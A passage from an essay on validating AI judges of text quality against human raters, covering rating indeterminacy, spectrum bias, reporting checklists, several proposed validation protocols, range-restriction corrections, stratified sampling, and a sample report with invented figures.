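The correlation of 0.09 probably understates the overlap. Both measures of hardness are averages over a limited number of raters, and noise in either one lowers the correlation. The human measure also combines experts and crowdworkers, whose ratings are nearly unrelated to each other. Leaving out the crowdworkers and the smaller judges barely changed the correlation (0.09), but that left only three people to measure human hardness.

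A summary can also count as hard in this sense when raters agree about it, because the model gives each summary a single quality value for all four dimensions. If everyone agreed that a summary was beautifully written but false, their ratings would be far from the model's predictions and it would count as hard. Cong and colleagues accept that their measure can reflect the model fitting poorly as well as raters disagreeing.

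Even so, differences of more than 20 points on consistency and coherence are too large to be noise in 1,600 summaries, and the gap on consistency persisted with only experts and larger judges. A developer who sends items to human reviewers only when people have tended to disagree about similar ones would miss many of the judge's unstable ratings. Cong and colleagues tried to use simple features, such as length and the number of digits, to predict which items were easy for people and hard for judges. Their predictor scored a random item of this kind higher than a random other item 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

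### Items with more than one defensible rating

Averaging works well for raters' mistakes, but not all disagreement comes from mistakes. If four people score an answer 1, 1, 5 and 5, the average is 3, a score that none of them gave. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single person may also consider several ratings reasonable, because the instructions are vague or the item lacks context. A comment might be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. Most validation studies make the rater choose one label, so they don't record which other labels the rater considered reasonable.

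They propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every label that could reasonably apply. Suppose 30% of people call a comment toxic when they have to choose, and 70% call it harmless. If nobody who chose "harmless" would also accept "toxic", 30% of people consider "toxic" reasonable. If three in ten of them would accept it, the share is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 51%

A moderator who wants to remove anything that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the forced choices are identical in both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if raters have instructions for what to do when several labels seem right.

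AI judges also differ in this respect when they assess the fluency of summaries both by forced choice and with response sets. When a judge's forced choice was the unfavourable label, the estimated probability that its response set included the favourable one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges. A judge can therefore match people's forced choices closely and still make different decisions about what to remove.

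The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to use it when both labels are reasonable. Otherwise, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets and measuring

average over items of Σ (share of judge's response sets with the label − share of people's response sets with it)²

where the sum runs over the labels and the judge answers each item several times. In the toxicity example, a judge that included "toxic" in 30% of its response sets when people included it in 51% would add 0.21², or 0.044, for that label. If a study already has forced choices, collecting both kinds of answer for about 100 items can be enough to estimate the rest.

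Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks and found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices could lead to results up to 31% worse than choosing it by their measure. In an earlier version of the study, they compared eight models as judges of toxic comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with forced choices. When they instead measured how often a judge's decisions to remove or keep a comment matched people's, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse.

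The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated people's response sets for these experiments. They varied how often people who chose the unfavourable label would also accept the favourable one, using the range they had found for the judges. When this was rare, KL divergence, which compares the full distributions of forced choices, picked judges almost as good as those their own measure picked. The difference grew once the rate reached about 20% to 30%. The experiments therefore show that forced choices can badly mislead a developer, but not how often this happens.

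The simulation also assumes that everyone who gives a particular forced choice on a task is equally likely to accept the other label, though people probably vary more than this. Raters would need more effort to provide real response sets, and a careless rater might accept every label.

It would still be worth asking raters which scores they would accept for items like the contested commit messages. When one person scores a message 1 and another scores it 3, current data don't show whether someone made a mistake, the two disagree, or the rubric is vague. If both would also accept a 2, a judge's score of 2 is defensible. If each rejects every score but their own, both would consider a 2 wrong, even though it is the average of their scores.

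## What a validation report should contain

Readers cannot check for most of the problems described so far if a report gives only the judge's overall agreement with human raters. They also need to know how much the human scores varied, which kinds of item the judge got wrong and in which direction, and how often the raters agreed with each other. Medical researchers had the same problem with diagnostic tests, and their reporting standards are older and more complete than any for AI judges.

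### Tests that look better on clear-cut patients

Researchers commonly study a diagnostic test in one of two ways. They can test everyone who arrives with suspicious symptoms and then find out who has the disease, or they can compare people already known to have it with a separate group who don't. The second way is cheaper, but it leads to spectrum bias, in which sensitivity and specificity both come out too high because the patients tend to be severely ill and the comparison group unusually healthy.

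*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, in which the second design overstated performance threefold. The measure was the diagnostic odds ratio:

Se / (1 − Se) × Sp / (1 − Sp)

A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 has an odds ratio of 16. If a study reported three times that, 48, the test would appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.87. The error is smaller than "threefold" suggests, but the test would still seem to miss only 13% of cases when it actually misses 20%.

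The same thing happens when people make the diagnosis. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory study of police officers trained to recognise drug use. For every drug given at more than one dose, the officers did worse at the lower dose. The study's highlighted accuracy figures came from high doses.

Spectrum bias isn't always large. When *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) left out four studies that had recruited people with no suspected disease, the other five gave a similar result. But their pooled sensitivity of 0.80 had an interval from 0.59 to 0.92, too wide to rule out a considerable bias.

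Medical journals responded with checklists. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, list 30 items that a study of diagnostic accuracy should report. Several of them would help a reader find hard cases:

- the intended use of the test
- whether the participants were a consecutive, random or convenience sample
- how severe the disease was in those who had it, and what the others had instead
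- a table of test results against true diagnoses
- which subgroup analyses the researchers had planned beforehand.

The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), a companion standard from 2011, cover comparisons between raters. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment* (2026) adapts them into a quality check that includes the range of participants, the raters' expertise and whether the raters worked independently. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) observe in *Agreeing on agreement analysis before conduct* that researchers tend to add agreement studies to a larger project without planning them, so these studies often need such a check.

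Publishing a checklist is not enough. According to *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Enforcement seems to help. In the journal *Radiology*, 56% of the accuracy studies from 2015 explained how they had sampled participants, compared with 93% of those from 2019, by which time STARD was mandatory. These figures come from only 66 articles, in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy?*

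### Seven proposals for AI judges

Official guidance on AI judges is brief. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. It recommends validating automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. Such a sample gives the right overall figure but may include very few hard items.

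Researchers have made more detailed proposals. Landesberg, Norman and colleagues and Arawjo each offer a checklist. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) proposes a minimum record of how a judge produced its verdicts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software from the research institute RAND that tests judges on rewritten answers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model from exam design. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that models the scores of several graders together.

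| Proposal | Source of reference labels | How it separates hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Landesberg | Any trusted scorer | Tests only on similar candidates |
| Norman and colleagues | Existing benchmarks | Adds a second benchmark |
| Yang and colleagues | Existing benchmarks | Reports each dataset separately |
| Dev and colleagues | Rewritten answers with known labels | Reports each type of rewriting separately |
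| Choi and colleagues | Human ratings, in the second phase only | Does not separate them |
| Arawjo | People, on a random sample | Does not separate them |
| Dubois and colleagues | People who score the same answers | Estimates disagreement on each question |

Landesberg recommends reporting the within-prompt correlation, the tie rate and recovery, all measured on candidates as similar to each other as those in real use. These figures would have exposed the problem with the judge whose pooled correlation rose to 0.82 when the sample included deliberately bad answers. Even among similar candidates, accuracy depends on the quality gap. On pairs that had tied under separate scoring, pairwise judging was right 78.5% of the time overall, ranging from 66.3% for the smallest gaps to 94.1% for the largest. Landesberg also suggests that choosing among four answers becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt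 correlation of about 0.4, but this threshold is rough. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.17 should be enough for 25% recovery, yet Landesberg's main judge had 0.27 and recovered only 21%.

The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol of Norman and colleagues has five steps: report kappa, show each pair in both orders, run the judge at least three times, use at least two contrasting benchmarks, and check any very consistent judge for position bias. Adding the second benchmark is the most useful step for finding problems with hard cases, since it showed Llama 3.3 70B falling from 5th place to 20th. However, that benchmark may still be very different from the developer's own material.

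The protocol's measure of position bias can also miss unstable verdicts. It measures how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of pairs, always picks the second on another 20%, and is consistent on the rest has a position bias of zero, even though 40% of its verdicts change with the order. Norman and colleagues measured this share in their audit but left it out of the protocol.

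Yang and colleagues show why a validation report should give results for each dataset separately. They compared the smallest and largest of four Qwen3 judges. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons, accuracy fell from 77.9% with the smallest judge to 76.9% with the largest. On LLMBar, whose pairs are designed to mislead a judge, it rose from 46.3% to 67.8%. Pooling the two datasets would show a gain of about 6 points, which is not close to the change on either one.

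They also recommend reporting how many verdicts the software could read and what it did with the rest. If a judge gives more unreadable answers on hard cases, dropping those answers raises its measured accuracy. In one of their experiments, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But the software had counted any unreadable initial verdict as a vote for the first answer and hadn't recorded how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

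RAND's software tests a judge with changes that should alter its verdict, such as rewriting a correct answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric, and changes that should not, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing. This can reveal that a judge is easily distracted, but the violations are designed to be easy to spot. A harder test makes subtle changes to records of AI agents' work. In that test, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations, and the other three judges missed 2 each. With so few cases, the interval for Opus's miss rate runs from about 14% to 56%.

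The software can also produce range enhancement. Dev and colleagues generated student essays to cover every score from 1 to 6 evenly, and the judges' correlations with the intended scores were between 0.90 and 0.96. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlation was 0.90 on these essays but 0.33 on paraphrases of ten real ones. The wider spread can't explain all of this drop, because the model's average error was also larger on the paraphrases, at 1.2 points compared with 0.48.

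Choi and colleagues use item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. A judge rates each item with its original prompt and three slightly altered versions. The model then sets

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where θ is the item's quality, α is how sharply the judge distinguishes quality under that prompt, and βₖ is the threshold for score k. The first phase checks whether the judge is consistent, partly by its marginal reliability:

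variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty)

Choi and colleagues accept reliability values above 0.70, but reliability falls when the items are similar. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.55 when rating whether summaries were consistent with their articles, possibly because nearly all of them were consistent. But GPT-4o scored 0.91 on the same summaries, so at least one judge found stable differences between them.

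The second phase compares the judge with human raters, but its two measures compare only the overall distributions of estimated quality. A judge that ranked every item backwards could have the same distribution as the human raters and pass. Slides from the conference presentation by Choi and colleagues do give correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 on language tasks and about zero on image tasks. The reliability formula averages the model's uncertainty over all items, but the uncertainty about each item would be more useful for finding hard cases.

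Arawjo's checklist requires prediction-powered inference even when the judge appears to agree well with human raters. This protects the estimate of the overall average from the judge's errors but gives almost no information about hard cases. If 10% of the material is hard, the recommended minimum of 30 random labels would include only about three hard items.

The framework by Dubois and colleagues can show where graders disagree. In its fullest form for this purpose, an answer's score depends on

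overall level + grader + model that wrote the answer + question + grader-by-question effect

The last term is large when a grader is unusually harsh or lenient on one question. The framework can also separate a constant offset from noise. In a simulated example, agreement between graders was below zero, but removing each grader's average leniency raised it substantially.

Estimating the last term requires several answers to each question, and the example has 50. With only one answer per question, a grader's particular trouble with a question can't be distinguished from random error. A developer with less data could group the questions into a few difficulty levels and estimate how much harsher or more lenient the judge becomes on the hard ones. NIST, the US standards agency, uses related statistical models in its report AI 800-3 to estimate how difficult benchmark questions are for the models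 being tested, rather than for judges.

### Correcting the figure or measuring again

If a sample's spread differs from that of the real material, a developer could use the range restriction formula to adjust the correlation. Psychologists who study hiring have long made such corrections but disagree about how large they should be.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that the field had overcorrected. Researchers had estimated the narrowing from studies of applicants and applied it to all studies. But many studies had tested current employees, whom employers had often chosen by other means. If the test has a correlation of c with the employer's own selection method, and hiring shrinks the spread on that method to a fraction v, the spread of test scores shrinks only to

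u = √(1 − c²(1 − v²))

If an employer hires the top 30% of applicants, the standard deviation of the hiring score among those hired is about 0.51 times that among all applicants (v = 0.51). If test scores correlate 0.5 with the hiring score (c = 0.5), the same ratio for test scores is 0.90 (u = 0.90), so little correction is needed. The simple formula then raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.33, whereas assuming u = 0.67 would raise it to 0.42. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.31, compared with 0.51 in an influential earlier estimate.

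Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that the narrowing among current employees can be substantial, so leaving it uncorrected would understate how well tests work. In the example above, u falls to 0.73 if c is 0.8. Sackett and colleagues answered that researchers should correct only when they have a credible estimate of u. The two sides mostly disagree about what to assume when nobody has measured u.

Unlike an employer, which can't observe the work of people it rejected, an AI developer can ask people to rate the outputs that the first sample left out. The correction formula also assumes that the judge's errors are the same size on hard items as on easy ones, which a study of hard cases needs to test. For example, the formula was badly wrong for the translation metric YiSi-2.

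Correcting a small correlation also increases its uncertainty. The judge whose correlation was 0.32 on near-ties had a correlation of 0.80 on the full range, and the formula recovers the 0.80 exactly when both figures are known precisely. With 100 near-ties, the corrected interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.91.

If the outputs are still available, measuring again on the right sample is better than correcting the correlation for range restriction. The correction is still useful for checking whether a difference in spread alone could explain why two published studies disagree. Anyone who uses it should report the original correlation and u next to the corrected figure.

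### Sampling more of the hard items

Suppose 10% of the material is hard, and a judge is right on 96% of easy items and 70% of hard ones. A random sample of 500 contains about 50 hard items. The 95% margin of error for the accuracy on them is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) = 0.127

or about 13 points. The judge's true accuracy on hard items could easily be 60% or 80%. With 250 hard items the margin is about 6 points.

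A developer can get 250 without labelling more items overall by using half the sample for hard ones. The raw accuracy over all 500 would then be 83%, which is too low because the sample has too many hard items. Weighting each stratum by its real share restores the overall figure:

0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 70% = 93.4%

This step, called reweighting, reduces precision very little here, widening the margin for overall accuracy from 2.2 to 2.3 points. Correlations and kappa need the same weights. Averaging the two strata's correlations would not give the pooled correlation, because it leaves out the difference between the strata.

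Reweighting works only if the developer knows how common hard items are. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* describes the same problem in medicine. When researchers collect patients and controls from a population of unknown size, they cannot work out how likely someone with a positive test is to have the disease. They can avoid this by starting from a defined group of people and recording what share of patients and of controls enters the study.

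To validate a judge, the developer could draw 2,500 items at random and have one person sort them quickly into easy and hard. If 250 are hard, the developer keeps all of those and a random 250 of the 2,250 easy ones. Each easy item then counts nine times as much as a hard one in the overall accuracy. The estimated 10% share of hard items has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, which could move the overall accuracy by only 0.3 points.

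The person who sorts the items should not also supply the reference labels, since sorting and scoring with the same ratings creates the false differences between strata that He and colleagues found. That person also should not use the judge's own scores to decide which items are hard. The sorting doesn't need to be perfect, because hard items mistakenly sorted as easy still count at their proper weight, and the overall figure stays correct.

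This design also works with prediction-powered inference. The developer applies the correction within each stratum, where items were chosen at random, and then combines the results, weighting each by its stratum's share.

### A one-page model report

The report below continues the example with invented numbers. The judge chooses between two draft replies to a customer's question.

| Item | Entry |
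|---|---|
| Judge | Named model version with its full prompt; scores each reply separately from 1 to 10 |
| Intended use | Choosing which of two drafts to send, for an English-language software help desk |
| Outside the intended use | Other languages; estimates of average quality |
| Sampling | 2,500 random pairs from October; one person scored both drafts, and the 250 pairs within one point count as hard; the study used all of these and 250 of the others |
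| Raters | Three other support agents per pair, who scored both drafts and picked the better one without seeing the judge's scores |
| Spread (standard deviation of human scores) | 2.0 points over all drafts; differences within a pair: 2.9 points overall, 0.8 on hard pairs |
| Pooled correlation, reweighted | 0.89 (0.86 to 0.91); prompt-only baseline 0.45 |
| Within-prompt correlation, reweighted | 0.93 (0.91 to 0.94) |
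| Within-prompt correlation, hard pairs | 0.59 (0.50 to 0.67) |
| Accuracy, easy pairs | 240 of 250, or 96% (93% to 98%) |
| Accuracy, hard pairs | 175 of 250, or 70% (64% to 76%) |
| Accuracy, reweighted | 93.4% (91% to 96%) |
| Agreement on easy pairs | Judge and one person 94%; two people 95% |
| Agreement on hard pairs | Judge and one person 65%; two people 66% |
| Direction of errors, hard pairs | Right on 109 of 130 when the longer draft was better, and on 66 of 120 when the shorter one was |
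| Ties and unreadable scores | 2 ties on easy pairs and 30 on hard pairs, each settled by a coin flip; no unreadable scores |
| Second run | Different choice on 1% of easy pairs and 14% of hard pairs |
| Planned in advance | Definition of hard; a pass mark of 60% for the lower end of the hard-pair interval |
| Not planned | Comparison by length |

Both overall correlations look excellent, including the within-prompt one, because 90% of the pairs have an obvious winner. The 70% on hard pairs looks poor by comparison, but much of the difficulty is in the drafts themselves, since two people agree on only 66% of those pairs and the judge agrees with a single person almost as often.

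More worrying, the judge's errors on hard pairs favor the longer draft. It is right 84% of the time when the longer draft is better but only 55% when the shorter one is, a difference of 29 points with a margin of about 11. If the help desk uses the judge, it could end up sending customers longer replies than they need.

### Cost, small strata and hindsight

A report like this takes more work than a single correlation. In the example, one person sorts 2,500 pairs and three people each judge 500, or 4,000 judgments in total. Finding 250 hard pairs by having three people judge a random sample would take about 7,500 judgments. A team that can collect only 100 hard pairs would still get a margin of error of 9 points. Several lines of the report, including the spread, the within-prompt correlation and the direction of errors, need no new labels if the developer has kept the individual scores and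 rated more than one answer per prompt.

Even this may be more than a low-stakes use needs. A developer who wants a rough ranking of very different systems could reasonably skip the hard stratum and say so in the statement of intended use.

Small strata are a more serious problem. If a developer splits a sample into ten strata and gives each a 95% interval, there is about a 40% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. A stratum with no observed errors can also give false reassurance, because 30 correct verdicts out of 30 are compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items per condition when agreement is perfect, with one small error in each direction, so that the correction doesn't treat the judge as flawless.

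It helps to use only two or three strata and to publish the number of items in each. If there are more strata, a hierarchical model like the one Dubois and colleagues use for individual graders can pull the estimates for small strata towards the overall average. This makes the estimates more stable but can hide a real failure in a small stratum, so the report should also include the raw counts.

A developer can also choose the strata after seeing the results. Someone who tries 20 unrelated ways of splitting the data has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the judge is equally good everywhere. A developer can likewise keep changing the definition of "hard" until the judge passes. Bossuyt and colleagues' rule for medical tests addresses both problems by letting researchers explore the data but requiring them to say which analyses they had planned.

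A validation report can include unplanned strata, because people find many failures only by reading the errors, as with the length problem in the model report. The developer should report that problem as an unplanned finding, then draw a new sample of hard pairs and check whether the judge still favours the longer draft.
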